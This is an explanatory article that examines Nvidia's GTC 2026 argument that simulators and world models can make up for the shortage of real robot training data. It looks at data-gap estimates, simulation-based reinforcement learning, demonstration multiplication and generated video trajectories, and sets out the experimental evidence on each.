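# Nvidia's GTC 2026 argument that computing power can replace scarce robot data

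## The shortage of robot data and Nvidia's answer to it

Nvidia is an American company whose processors do much of the world's AI computing. At its main GTC developer conference, in San Jose on 16 March 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang argued that real-world recordings will never be enough to train robots, and that simulators and generative models can supply the rest of the data. The slogan in the keynote was "Compute is data", meaning that a company can buy computing power and use it to generate the training data it lacks. Most roboticists agree that there is a shortage, but they disagree about how large it is and what will end it.

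### What a robot learns from

The program that moves a modern robot is usually a policy, a trained model that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. Nvidia's GR00T N1, an open model for humanoid robots, is a typical example. It is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a type that developers build on top of a model already trained on images and text. According to Nvidia's paper *GR00T N1* (2025), the policy takes in a camera image, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction, and outputs the next 16 motor commands.

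To train such a policy, developers need trajectories. A trajectory records what the robot saw and the commands it carried out at each moment of one attempt at a task. The recorded commands are necessary because they are the network's training target. The training software mixes them with random noise, and the network learns to recover them using the image, the joint positions and the instruction.

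A model can learn from web images and text what an apple is and what "put it on the bottom shelf" means, but nobody has had a reason to post the motor commands for doing it. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, researchers at the startup Physical Intelligence said that robot actions are not available online, "so we need to create the data sets ourselves".

Video can supply some of the missing data. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, much of it showing people cooking, stacking cups or folding laundry. But *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) explains that software still struggles to recover the exact three-dimensional motion of fingers and objects from a flat image, and small errors matter when a gripper has to grasp something.

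Existing recordings are hard to pool because each is tied to an embodiment, a particular robot body with its own joints, hands and cameras. A command that closes one robot's hand may not work on another. *GR00T N1* describes the existing data as an archipelago of "data islands".

So companies make trajectories by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while software records the session. For GR00T N1, Nvidia's operators wore wrist trackers and finger-tracking gloves. Software converted their movements into joint positions for a Fourier GR-1 humanoid 20 times a second and saved them alongside the view from the robot's head camera. In the spring of 2026, a reporter for the newsletter Understanding AI watched men in virtual reality headsets do similar work in China, making humanoids open fridges, sweep up trash and move pillows.

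With this method, eight hours of work yield eight hours of data, as Goldberg told UC Berkeley News in an interview that The Robot Report also ran as *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). *GR00T N1* identifies the same problem, that robot data "scales linearly with human labor". A company that wants twice as much data must pay for twice as many operator hours, and it usually needs more robots as well.

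### How large the gap is

Goldberg's estimate that the gap is 100,000 years has become the standard one. He published it in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 and was still defending it in January 2026 in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026). He calculates that a person would need roughly 100,000 years to read the words and view the images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings and took somewhat less than a year to collect. At that pace, collecting a robot dataset to match ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

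He has described the first half of the calculation in two ways. In the editorial, he counts text and images, and credits the conversion to a 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. In the interview with UC Berkeley News, he mentions only text. The order of magnitude holds up either way. Someone reading 250 words a minute without sleep would read about 13 trillion words in 100,000 years, and large language models train on trillions of words.

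The second half is weaker because it assumes that an hour of robot data is worth an hour of reading, which nobody has shown. Goldberg suspects that robots need more data than chatbots, since physical work is harder. The second half also assumes that the pace of collection stays constant, but the pace grows linearly with labour, so hiring more people would bring the date closer. A hundred thousand years is about 877 million hours, or one year's full-time work for some 440,000 operators, if every paid hour gave an hour of usable data. The main obstacle would then be the very large payroll rather than the time needed.

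In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton made a similar estimate, taking as his target the two trillion tokens (word fragments) used to train the language model Llama 2. Because successive camera frames are mostly redundant, he counted one useful token per frame, at ten frames a second. At that rate, a robot running day and night would need about 6,300 years. He raised this to 70,000 years to allow for idle time and useless footage. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 70 years. If every year of robot data also comes with ten years' worth of simulation and another ten of human video, and if the benefits multiply, the job takes about eight months and perhaps a billion dollars. Paxton acknowledges that this result depends heavily on the benefits multiplying. If the hard part of robotics turns out to be the contact between a gripper and the things it touches,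 extra video and simulation may shorten the work much less.

Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence sees a much smaller gap than Goldberg's factor of 100,000. Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* quotes him putting the gap between his company's robot data and the datasets behind models that handle both images and text at a factor of 10 to 100.

This spread arises partly because published figures for the supply of robot data count different things. The largest is the "few million hours" of teleoperation data that an Nvidia researcher mentioned at the company's GTC Washington conference in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to turn the data problem in robotics into a compute problem*.

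| Size | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 88 hours | Nvidia's own teleoperation of the GR-1 humanoid for GR00T N1 | *GR00T N1* |
| 3,289 hours | All real-robot recordings in GR00T N1's pretraining: ten datasets, nine of them from outside Nvidia | *GR00T N1* |
| 3,500 hours | ABC-130K, the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks as of September 2026 | Understanding AI |
| About 1 year (8,800 hours) | The largest teleoperation dataset Goldberg knew of in August 2025 | Goldberg |
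| "Few million hours" | Teleoperation data available to models such as GR00T | The Decoder |

The first four figures are consistent with one another. Goldberg's one year is close to the roughly 10,000 hours that, by Paxton's account, Physical Intelligence gathered in a year for its first model, and a private company can be expected to hold more data than the open datasets do. The "few million hours" figure is far too high as a measure of what Nvidia's models train on, since it is about a thousand times all the real data that went into GR00T N1. If it were right, Goldberg's gap would shrink from 100,000-fold to a few hundredfold. The speaker may have meant every recording that every company holds, or may have counted recordings of people as well as robots.

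The total is much larger if it includes data recorded by people without robots. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which the robotics startup published in November 2025, reported 270,000 hours of real manipulation data, with 10,000 more arriving every week, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". By April 2026 the total had passed half a million hours, or 57 years. Generalist explained in that later announcement that the pretraining set contains no robot data. People recorded it by wearing cheap sensing devices while they did ordinary tasks. Scale AI, a data supplier, collected more than 100,000 hours of what IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* calls real-world robotics data in 2025, for a library that serves autonomous vehicles and drones as well as robots. Goldberg's editorial also reports that machines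 from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, have gathered 22 years of data while sorting parcels. Those machines run on their own, with people helping when one drops a package, whereas his one-year figure refers to data from teleoperation.

### From the data pyramid to "compute is data"

Nvidia's answer took shape over about a year. When Huang launched GR00T N1 at GTC on 18 March 2025, he already paired the model with "new data-generation and robot-learning frameworks" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The accompanying paper arranged the training data in a pyramid. Web data and videos of people form the base. The middle layer is synthetic data, generated either by a physics simulator, which computes motion and contact from programmed equations, or by a generative model that produces video. Real robot trajectories are at the top. The data get scarcer and more specific to the particular robot with each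 layer up. The lower layers are supposed to give the policy general knowledge of how scenes look and how tasks are done, and the robot trajectories are supposed to teach it to apply that knowledge on a physical robot.

GR00T N1, the model that introduced the pyramid, relied more on real robots than the drawing suggests. Real robots, the tip of the pyramid, supplied the most training hours at 3,289, followed by human video at 2,517, simulation at 1,743 and generated video at 827. The last two, both synthetic, made up 31% of the total. These figures leave out the web images and text that had already trained the vision-language part of the model, which would widen the base a great deal. Most of the real robot data came from other organisations, above all AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker whose dataset contributed 1,979 hours.

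By GTC Washington, seven months later, Nvidia was giving synthetic data the main role. Its researchers spoke of a "big data gap in robotics" and described simulated data as limitless in theory. They said robots would learn to generalise to every task "when synthetic data surpasses the web-scale data". The March paper had placed synthetic data in the middle of the pyramid, above a larger base of web data.

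The March 2026 keynote took the argument further. A film that Huang narrated describes the world as "massively diverse, unpredictable, full of edge cases" and concludes, "Real world data will never be enough to train for every scenario" (Nvidia, 2026). Enough hours of recording would answer Goldberg's concern, but the keynote's argument is that some combination of object, lighting and mishap will be missing however long people record. That is hard to dispute, but it applies to simulation too. A simulator can produce endless variations of the situations that someone has thought to model, but it has no special way to produce the others.

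In the film's account, developers first use internet video and human demonstrations to train world models, which are neural networks that predict what happens next in a scene. They then generate synthetic data in bulk with "classical and neural simulation" (physics simulators and world models) and train policies on that data. The passage ends with the claim that "with enough compute, developers everywhere are closing the physical AI data gap" ("physical AI" is Nvidia's term for AI that runs machines in the real world).

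Huang described the hardware as three computers. One trains the models, one generates synthetic data and runs simulations, and one runs the finished policy inside the robot. Quartz had matched them at the Washington event to Nvidia's DGX systems for training, RTX servers for simulation, and Jetson or IGX modules for the robot. If synthetic data can replace teleoperation, money that would have paid operators goes to Nvidia's simulation computers, and more goes to its training computers because they have more data to process.

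The software Nvidia announced that day included Cosmos 3, a world model; Newton 1.0, a physics engine; Isaac Lab 3.0, a framework for training robots in simulation; and GR00T N1.7, along with a preview of its successor, GR00T N2 (Nvidia, 2026). The company also introduced the Physical AI Data Factory Blueprint, a reference design for producing training data.

About a week later, Nvidia summed up the event on its blog under the heading "Compute Is Data: Real-World Data Is No Longer the Moat". A moat, in business, is an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy, so Nvidia was claiming that companies with large stores of recordings had lost their lead. Yet both the blog post and the launch announcement describe a process that still needs some recorded data. The post describes the Blueprint as a way to build datasets "from limited real-world inputs", and the announcement, in GamesBeat's *Nvidia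 announces open physical AI data factory blueprint for robots and more*, describes turning "limited training data" into large datasets.

### Three claims in one slogan

"Compute is data" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next. To distinguish them, let R be the hours of real robot data used to train a policy, S the hours of synthetic data, and P(R, S) the policy's success rate on a physical robot.

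The mildest claim is that synthetic data supplements real data, meaning that P(R, S) is higher than P(R, 0). Nvidia's phrase about limited real-world inputs implies no more than this. To test the claim, researchers would train two policies on the same real recordings, add synthetic data to only one, and run both on a real robot enough times to rule out luck. Both policies should get the same amount of training, since any gain might otherwise come from the extra training.

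The blog's heading depends on a stronger claim, that synthetic data replaces most of the real data. In the notation, P(r, S) must match P(R, 0) even though r is a small fraction of R. Showing this requires an exchange rate, meaning the number of synthetic hours that can replace one real hour on a given task. How easily synthetic data can be produced does not determine that rate. Paxton cites research by Nvidia's robotics group and others that turned 10 real demonstrations into 1,000 simulated ones, but he assumes a tenfold saving from simulation rather than a hundredfold one, which is also a guess. The rate may differ sharply between tasks. Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for robots that walk or fly but calls it "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. A fair test would also have to count in r every real recording used to make the synthetic data. For instance, Nvidia generated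 GR00T N1's 827 hours of synthetic video with a video model it had first tuned on all 88 hours of its own teleoperation.

The boldest reading of Nvidia's argument is that more compute reliably makes robots more capable. The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to swap robotics' data problem for a compute problem* (2026) interprets the strategy this way, with developers limited by the computing power they are willing to pay for rather than by a fleet collecting data. An Nvidia forum post, *Synthetic Data is having a moment at GTC 2026* (2026), describes a loop in which better models generate better synthetic data, which in turn trains better models. For the boldest reading to hold, P would have to keep rising as compute grows by several orders of magnitude while R stays fixed, and it would have to do so on tasks the policy has never seen. The rise would also have to be regular enough for small experiments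 to predict the results of large ones.

Developers of language models have curves of this kind, and Generalist has published one for robots, in which the error on a new task falls as a power of the number of trajectories in pretraining. But its trajectories are all real-world recordings, and the curve measures how well the model predicts the next action, which is only a proxy for completing the task. Supporting Nvidia's version would require a similar curve that plots completed tasks against the amount of synthetic data. If that curve flattens early, adding processors will stop helping until someone records more real-world data, though the two milder claims could still be true.

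## Making robot data in physics simulators

Developers get training data from a physics simulator in two ways. They can let simulated robots practise a task by trial and error, or record a person doing the task a few times and use software to turn those recordings into thousands of variations. Trial and error needs no recordings, but someone has to write a formula that scores the robot at every moment. Generating variations from recordings needs only a test of whether the task succeeded at the end.

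### Practice by trial and error

Learning from practice is called reinforcement learning. The policy tries actions, a formula turns the results into a number known as the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Nvidia's software for this is Isaac Lab, an open-source framework that runs on top of a physics engine. The company's paper on it, *Isaac Lab* (2025), sets out what happens each time the policy acts. For a four-legged robot learning to walk, the loop goes roughly like this:

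1. The policy takes in the robot's state, such as its joint angles, its tilt and the speed it should be walking at. It outputs a target angle for each joint.
2. A motor model turns those targets into torques. It can include the delays and torque limits of the real motors.
3. The physics engine finds which surfaces are touching, solves for the forces between them and moves every body forward by a few milliseconds. It usually does this several times per command.
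4. Isaac Lab calculates the reward and checks whether the attempt is over, for example because the robot has fallen. Fallen robots start again.
5. The policy receives the new state and acts again. After a batch of these steps, the learning algorithm updates the policy.

Contact forces are the hard part of the physics. When a foot lands, the force from the ground depends on every other contact at that moment, so the solver has to find all the forces at once. They must stop surfaces from passing through each other without pulling them together, and friction can't exceed the pushing force times a friction coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.6, a foot pressing on the floor with 100 newtons can resist up to 60 newtons of sideways force before it slips.

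Nvidia's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* gives the settings for simulating a robot arm learning to pick up a cube. The physics advances in steps of 1/120 of a second, each split in two. The solver reaches an answer by repeated correction, making up to 20 passes each time.

The developer writes the reward as a formula. For a target speed of 1 metre per second, a simple formula is exp(−4(v − 1)²), where v is the robot's actual speed. A robot moving at the target speed gets a reward of 1 at each step, a robot at half that speed gets 0.37, and one standing still gets 0.02. Developers usually subtract penalties for unwanted behaviour. Nvidia says Disney's robot of Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, learned in simulation to manage its own heat and reduce impact noise.

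The usual learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), judges an action by the rewards that follow it. In the simplest version it adds them up as

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. A second network estimates the total to expect from the state at step t. If G_t beats the estimate, the update makes that action more probable in similar states, and if G_t falls short, less probable. PPO also limits how far one update can change the policy, because a single unlucky batch could otherwise wipe out earlier progress.

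The Newton physics engine runs the third step of the loop, and Isaac Lab handles the rest. Nvidia founded the Newton project with Google DeepMind and Disney Research. Developers can swap Newton for PhysX, Nvidia's older engine, without changing the task, the reward or the training algorithm, so they can easily test a policy in both. If the policy works in only one engine, it has probably learned to exploit a quirk of that engine's physics. Newton has a separate solver for cables and cloth. Newton can also model contact over a patch of surface instead of at a few points, which captures how a grip resists twisting.

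A robot running an untrained policy falls so often that it would break before the policy got enough practice. Simulators provide that practice by running thousands of virtual copies of the robot at once on a GPU, the parallel processor that Nvidia is known for. Older systems computed the physics on ordinary processors and trained the network on a GPU, which wasted time copying data between the two. Isaac Gym, the 2021 predecessor of Isaac Lab, did both on the GPU and cut training times from days to hours.

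In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues used a single workstation GPU to train walking policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and twenty for uneven ground. Both policies then ran on the real robot.

Larger setups are faster still. Isaac Lab ran more than 900,000 steps a second, including the time spent on learning, when it used eight GPUs to train 16,384 simulated copies of a robot arm and hand to grasp an object. If each step simulated a sixtieth of a second, that would be over four hours of experience every second.

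These hours are not comparable with hours of teleoperation. Most early attempts fail, and PPO discards each batch after learning from it, so training produces a policy, not a dataset. Developers who want trajectories for another model have to run the finished policy and record it. Nvidia has done this for navigation, using policies trained in Isaac Lab to produce data for fine-tuning GR00T N1.5, a successor to GR00T N1.

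The 900,000 figure is also for a policy that works without cameras. Drawing images for thousands of robots usually takes longer than computing their physics. Isaac Lab's most realistic camera ran out of memory beyond 48 copies on one GPU. A less demanding version, which draws many views as tiles of one large image, scaled to several thousand.

A common way to avoid the cost is to train a first policy on the exact object positions stored in the simulator, then train a second policy to imitate it from camera images. Only the second can run on a real robot, which doesn't have access to the exact positions of objects.

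### Why walking came first

Legged robots benefited from this method well before robot hands did, largely because walking is easier to simulate and score. A walking policy can work from joint angles and a tilt sensor, so the simulator doesn't need to render images. The same robot model can be used throughout, and a script can generate the stairs and slopes. Feet touch the ground in only a few places, and a robot that lands slightly wrong can often recover on its next step. Speed and balance also give a useful score from the start of training, when the robot still falls most of the time.

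Handling objects is harder in nearly all of these ways. The policy usually needs cameras, and each new object needs a model with the right shape, weight and friction. Fitting a peg into a hole involves sustained contact, so a small error in the simulated forces can change whether the peg goes in. A hand with many joints can move in many more ways, and if it never happens to pick up the object, the policy learns nothing from a reward for lifting.

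Simulated practice has worked well for training robots to walk. Researchers at the Robotics and AI Institute trained Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, in Isaac Lab and then ran it at up to 5.2 metres per second, nearly three times its default limit. The policy needed no further training on the real robot, partly because the researchers had closely modelled the motors' delays and torque limits. Agility Robotics also used Isaac Lab to train Digit, a humanoid that it has deployed with the logistics company GXO and the manufacturer Schaeffler, according to Nvidia's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026).

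After locomotion, simulation training has also worked for manipulation where the task is narrow and someone has modelled the parts precisely. *Isaac Lab* cites assembly policies that succeeded in 83% to 99% of attempts on real robots with no real-world training. A later project trained policies for about 80 assemblies, and these succeeded around 80% of the time both in simulation and in reality. By November 2026, the move from locomotion to manipulation was "taking center stage" at the Conference on Robot Learning, according to *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) on Nvidia's blog.

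### Multiplying demonstrations

For many manipulation tasks, it is easier to show a robot what to do than to write a reward for it. *DexMimicGen* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns a few demonstrations into many. The system extends MimicGen, an earlier program for single arms with simple grippers, to robots with two arms and multi-fingered hands.

An operator first steers the robot through the task five to ten times. Then a person or a set of hand-written rules divides each recording into segments that each concern one object, such as grasping a cup or setting it on a shelf. The software then automatically scatters the objects at random in a new simulated scene, picks a recording, and moves each segment to its object's new position.

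The method assumes that if the hand moves with the cup, the same grasp will still work. For each moment in the segment, the software computes a new hand pose:

T_new = T_object_new · inverse(T_object_old) · T_hand_old

Each T is a matrix that stores a position and an orientation. The rightmost multiplication gives the recorded hand pose relative to the object's old pose. The next one places that relative pose at the object's new location.

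Suppose the cup was at (40, 20) in the recording and the hand was at (40, 10), measured in centimetres and seen from above. The hand's offset from the cup was (0, −10). In the new scene, the cup is at (60, 30) and has been turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. Turning the offset by the same amount gives (10, 0), and adding the cup's position puts the hand at (70, 30). The hand also turns 90 degrees. If the recorded hand then moved to (40, 15), the new one moves to (65, 30), so it approaches the same side of the cup.

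The software joins the segments by adding a movement from the hand's current position to the start of the next segment. It copies the finger movements unchanged. The simulated robot then replays the whole sequence without reacting to what happens along the way, and the software keeps the result only if the task succeeded.

Two arms also need coordinated timing. When they pick up separate objects, each follows its own segments at its own pace. When they lift a tray together, both follow the same transformation and finish at the same time. If one arm has to pour a ball into a bowl before the other moves the bowl, the second arm waits until the first has finished pouring.

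The replay is necessary because the formula is pure geometry and doesn't account for whether the arm can reach the new pose or will knock something over on the way. In three household tasks, 29%, 44% and 76% of the attempts succeeded, so 1,000 good demonstrations of the hardest one, flipping a cup, would take about 3,400 attempts. Failures use only computing time, but they probably cluster in awkward layouts. If so, the finished dataset contains fewer of the situations where a robot most needs practice.

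Jiang and colleagues used 60 human demonstrations to generate 21,000 across nine tasks. They trained one set of policies on the human demonstrations alone and another on 1,000 generated demonstrations per task, and tested both in simulation. The generated data raised the success rate from 0.7% to 76% for putting things away in a drawer, and from 3.3% to 81% for assembling two pieces.

The gain came mostly from moving the objects around. When the researchers made 1,000 trajectories by replaying the originals in their original positions with some random noise, the assembly policy reached only 13%, against 74% for the same type of network trained on DexMimicGen's data. Increasing the number of DexMimicGen trajectories from 100 to 500 and then 1,000 brought large improvements, but going from 1,000 to 5,000 did not always bring any. "Compute is data" may therefore have a limit, since the returns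 from a fixed set of demonstrations can run out quickly.

The researchers also tried the method on a real Fourier GR-1 humanoid that had to sort cans. A policy trained on four human demonstrations never succeeded, while one trained on 40 generated demonstrations succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The software worked out each movement in a simulated copy of the scene, and the real robot then carried it out while its cameras recorded, so the training data was not purely simulated. The method saved operators' time but still took robot time, and people had to reset the scene between attempts.

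### GR00T N1's 6,500 hours

Nvidia used DexMimicGen at a much larger scale for GR00T N1. According to *GR00T N1*, the company generated 780,000 simulated trajectories in 11 hours, which it equates to 6,500 hours of human demonstration, or nine months around the clock. That is about 590 hours of demonstration for each hour of generation. A human operator would need more than 800 eight-hour days to record as much.

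This example supports the slogan best, because the rate depends mainly on how many simulations run at once, and a company can run more by adding processors. The total of 6,500 hours may be too high, though. Pretraining used 540,000 of these trajectories, but Nvidia's tally of the data lists only 1,743 hours of simulation, or less than 12 seconds per trajectory. If the others were equally short, the total would be about 2,500 hours and the rate about 230 hours of data per hour. Perhaps the 6,500 hours are an estimate of how long a person would have taken to do the same tasks.

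A bigger problem is that hours measure the amount of data but not its variety. Nvidia generated the 540,000 pretraining trajectories from a few dozen human demonstrations, roughly 10,000 to 20,000 per demonstration. All of them show a GR-1 humanoid moving an object from one place on a table to another. Nvidia made 10,000 trajectories for each of 54 pairings of start and end points, such as plates, baskets and shelves.

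The company varied the objects and their positions, and added distracting objects so that the policy would have to use the instruction. But the hand's movements remain close copies of the operators' movements. If no operator ever caught a slipping object and gripped it again, replaying the recordings on more processors will not add that skill.

The method also works only for things a simulator can represent. *GR00T N1* describes liquids and articulated objects, meaning those with moving parts, as "extremely challenging to simulate". Nvidia did simulate some simple cases, including putting an object into a drawer, cabinet or microwave and closing it. Its engineers rank cables among the hardest objects to simulate reliably, because they bend, touch themselves and change shape with the force on them. A factory that wants a robot to plug in hoses can't count on getting 590 hours of experience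 per hour until someone builds a realistic cable model.

### What people still supply

Someone has to build the task before a simulator can produce data. An ordinary 3D model or engineering drawing of a gripper shows what the gripper looks like. The physics engine also needs its mass, the shape to use for collisions, the range of each joint and the strength of its motors, and traditionally a person enters these one by one, as PyTorchKR's *SimReady 에셋으로 Isaac Sim에서 UR17G 팔이 캔을 옮기는 픽 앤 플레이스 만들기* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, explains.

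Someone also has to arrange the scene and define what counts as success. Reinforcement learning requires a reward, and DexMimicGen requires source demonstrations and rules for splitting them into segments. In the notation for the slogan's claims, S can grow overnight, but only for tasks prepared this way.

Nvidia has tried to reduce the modelling work with SimReady assets, 3D models that already include the physical properties a simulator needs. On 21 October 2026 it released a library of more than 2,000 of them. Making good assets can still require measuring real objects. Samsung plans to use Newton to generate training data for robots that connect cables and hoses in refrigerators, and Lightwheel is tuning the simulated parts to match real ones.

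Coding agents now do much of the work of setting up and running training in simulation. In Nvidia's *How to Train a Cross-Embodiment Robot Navigation Policy with AI Agents* (August 2026), an agent prepares the simulated scene, runs a small trial, launches the training, diagnoses failures and compares the resulting policies. A developer chooses the robot, the source of the scene and the navigation goal, and people must approve the scene, the trial run and the final choice of policy. Training starts from an existing navigation policy and learns corrections to it for the new robot, so the agent does not design the behaviour from scratch.

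*Build a Robot Pick-and-Place Simulation with SimReady Assets* (Bailey, 2026), a tutorial from November, shows how to make a simulated arm pick up a drinks can, using ready-made models of the arm, the gripper and the can. According to PyTorchKR, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote the code that assembles the scene and controls the arm.

But the can always stands in the same place and the robot has no camera, so the scene works but doesn't provide varied data. According to the forum post, the gripper had passed an automatic check of its joints, but the test of whether it could grip and lift an object had not run in PhysX. Users have to check that themselves in the finished scene.

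Isaac Lab 3.0, which Nvidia released on 9 November 2026 after an early version in March, brings agents into the main framework. Researchers can use them to set up training environments from SimReady assets. In one test, a robot hand that relies on cameras trained up to 2.5 times as fast in version 3.0 with Newton as in version 2.3 with PhysX. According to Docca, the company MicroAGI has automated the creation and calibration of its simulated environments for a robot arm that swaps Ethernet cables.

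Developers are therefore shifting from writing code to setting goals and checking results. Nvidia's *Into the Omniverse* (2026) describes developers who give agents instructions in plain language, then review the simulation and ask for changes. Checking may be hard to hand over to agents, because a scene can run without errors and still have the wrong friction. A policy trained in that scene would learn the wrong grip.

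Demonstrations are harder to automate than scenes, since they have to come from someone who can do the task. At the same conference, Nvidia introduced Video to Data, a workflow that converts video of people into simulated robot demonstrations. It could spare operators from steering a robot, but someone still has to do the task on camera.

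## Making robot data with world models

A world model can produce robot data without anyone building a simulation or demonstrating the task. It takes a picture of a scene and a written instruction, and generates a video of the robot following the instruction. The video can include things that physics simulators handle badly, such as cloth and liquids. But it contains no motor commands, so another network has to estimate them, and nothing guarantees that the motion is physically possible.

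### From a picture to a video

Nvidia uses the term "neural trajectory" for generated video with estimated commands attached. For GR00T N1, it made 827 hours of neural trajectories from 88 hours of teleoperation. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye et al., 2025) describes the procedure in more detail and tests it on more tasks. Several of its authors had also worked on GR00T N1.

The process starts with an image-to-video model, which continues a scene from one picture and some text. Training on internet footage teaches such models how people and objects move, but little about any particular robot. Jang and colleagues gave four of them pictures of a GR-1 humanoid along with instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged that the models followed the instructions at most 6% of the time. After further training on 100 recordings of the robot, they followed them 28% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the kind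 of instruction. The judging rules for the models without this further training automatically failed any video that showed human hands in place of robot arms, presumably because that was a common mistake.

The first step is to post-train the video model on real recordings of the robot. *GR00T N1* reports using all 88 hours of recordings, but it also gives the amount as 3,000 clips of 81 frames, which would be under four hours at the robot's 20 frames a second. The model may have seen only a short piece of each recording. In DreamGen, the researchers usually trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged, so that the model would keep what it had learned from the internet.

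The model then needs a starting frame and a new instruction. For GR00T N1, Nvidia reused the opening frames of its real recordings. A commercial language model that can read images identified the objects in each frame and wrote new instructions for moving them, leaving out physically impossible moves. From one picture of a table, the video model could show the robot putting a cucumber in a basket with its right hand, or a spray bottle in a bowl with its left.

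Nvidia generated about 300,000 clips this way, averaging ten seconds each. One GPU took two minutes to make a second of video.

Some clips don't match their instructions, so Nvidia used a language model to check eight frames from each clip and reject any clip that didn't follow its instruction precisely. Nvidia then captioned "the filtered-out videos", which seems to mean that it gave each rejected clip a new instruction matching what the clip showed. That would be sensible, because a video of a robot picking up the wrong fruit is still a usable example of picking up that fruit.

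### Recovering the commands

An inverse dynamics model supplies the commands that the video lacks. It takes two frames and estimates the commands that moved the robot from one to the other:

(a_t, a_(t+1), …) = f(x_t, x_(t+H))

Here x_t is the frame at time t, a_t is the command at that time, and H is the number of steps between the two frames. Researchers train the network on real recordings, where they know the commands, and then run it on generated video. It estimates the commands for one pair of frames, moves forward one frame and repeats.

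This task is easier than a policy's because the network's input shows where the arm ended up. Jang and colleagues withheld the instruction and the robot's joint positions from the network so that it would learn only how the robot's movements look on camera.

Latent actions are an alternative that requires no recorded commands. An encoder network compares the current frame with a later one and compresses the difference into a short code. A decoder network then has to reconstruct the later frame from the current frame and the code:

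z_t = encoder(x_t, x_(t+H))

predicted x_(t+H) = decoder(x_t, z_t)

The decoder already has the current frame, so the code needs to describe only what changed. The code must also be very short during training. In DreamGen it is 16 symbols from an alphabet of eight, or 48 bits, which is far too little to store a picture but enough to record something like "the right arm moved left".

Because these networks don't need commands, the researchers could train them on 5,721 hours of footage of robots, simulations and people. *GR00T N1* shows similar codes for the same arm movement in eight embodiments, one of them human.

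A robot's motors can't execute latent actions, so Nvidia treats them as commands for an extra, imaginary robot with its own input and output layers in the policy network. The imaginary and real robots share the middle of the network, so training on these examples may still help the policy control the real one. GR00T N1's generated clips had both types of label.

The clips also lack the joint positions that a policy normally receives. Jang and colleagues filled those inputs with zeros, which did no harm in preliminary tests.

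### What the generated data added

*GR00T N1* includes a small experiment on whether neural trajectories help when the finished model learns a specific task. Nvidia fine-tuned some policies on demonstrations alone and others on an equal mix of demonstrations and neural trajectories. In RoboCasa, a benchmark of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, 3,000 neural trajectories per task raised the success rate by 4.2 percentage points when the policy had 30 demonstrations per task, by 8.8 points with 100, and by 6.8 points with 300.

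On a real GR-1, the average gain over eight tasks was 5.8 points. Nvidia ran ten trials of most tasks, so the gain is about four extra successes in 75 trials, which could be due to chance. The experiment covers only the last stage of training, so it does not measure what the 827 hours contributed to the general model.

DreamGen provides better evidence. It tested nine tasks on three real robots, training GR00T N1 on about a tenth of the available demonstrations for the GR-1 and Franka tasks and a quarter for the SO-100 tasks. It then added generated data, and for comparison trained another policy on all the real demonstrations.

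| Robot and task | Few real demonstrations | Few real plus generated | All real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR-1: hammering | 60% | 65% | 75% |
| GR-1: wiping | 37% | 49% | 50% |
| GR-1: folding | 27% | 37% | 67% |
| GR-1: stacking bowls | 25% | 35% | 85% |
| Franka arm: pick and place | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Franka arm: stacking cubes | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Franka arm: scooping sweets | 20% | 30% | 40% |
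| SO-100 arm: pick and place | 17% | 26% | 36% |
| SO-100 arm: tic-tac-toe | 25% | 65% | 40% |

With ten trials per task on the GR-1, a ten-point gain is one extra success, so no single row is strong evidence. But all nine scores rose, which is unlikely to be chance. Results were less consistent for Diffusion Policy, an older method, whose hammering score fell from 35% to 15%.

This is good evidence that adding generated data to the same real data improves performance, or P(R, S) > P(R, 0), but it does not support replacing real data with generated data. Training on all the real demonstrations worked better than training on the mixture in eight of the nine tasks. On the GR-1, 300 generated trajectories per task improved performance less than a third as much as using the full 100 real ones did.

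Results on RoboCasa allow a rough estimate of how many generated trajectories match one demonstration. Jang and colleagues added 10,000 generated trajectories per task, which raised success from 17.4% to 23.3% with 30 demonstrations per task, and from 32.1% to 39.9% with 100. If success rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, the generated data had the same effect as about 19 more demonstrations in the first case and 64 more in the second. One demonstration was therefore worth roughly 150 to 500 generated trajectories.

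Even that may overstate how much the generated data helped. The researchers had trained the video model on 1,200 human demonstrations, or 50 per task if they were spread evenly. In the test that gave the policy 30 demonstrations per task, some of the gain may therefore have come from the extra demonstrations the video model had seen.

Policies trained only on generated trajectories succeeded at the kitchen tasks 20.6% of the time on average. They closed a drawer in 82% of attempts but averaged under 5% on the eight pick-and-place tasks, where the gripper has to line up precisely with the object.

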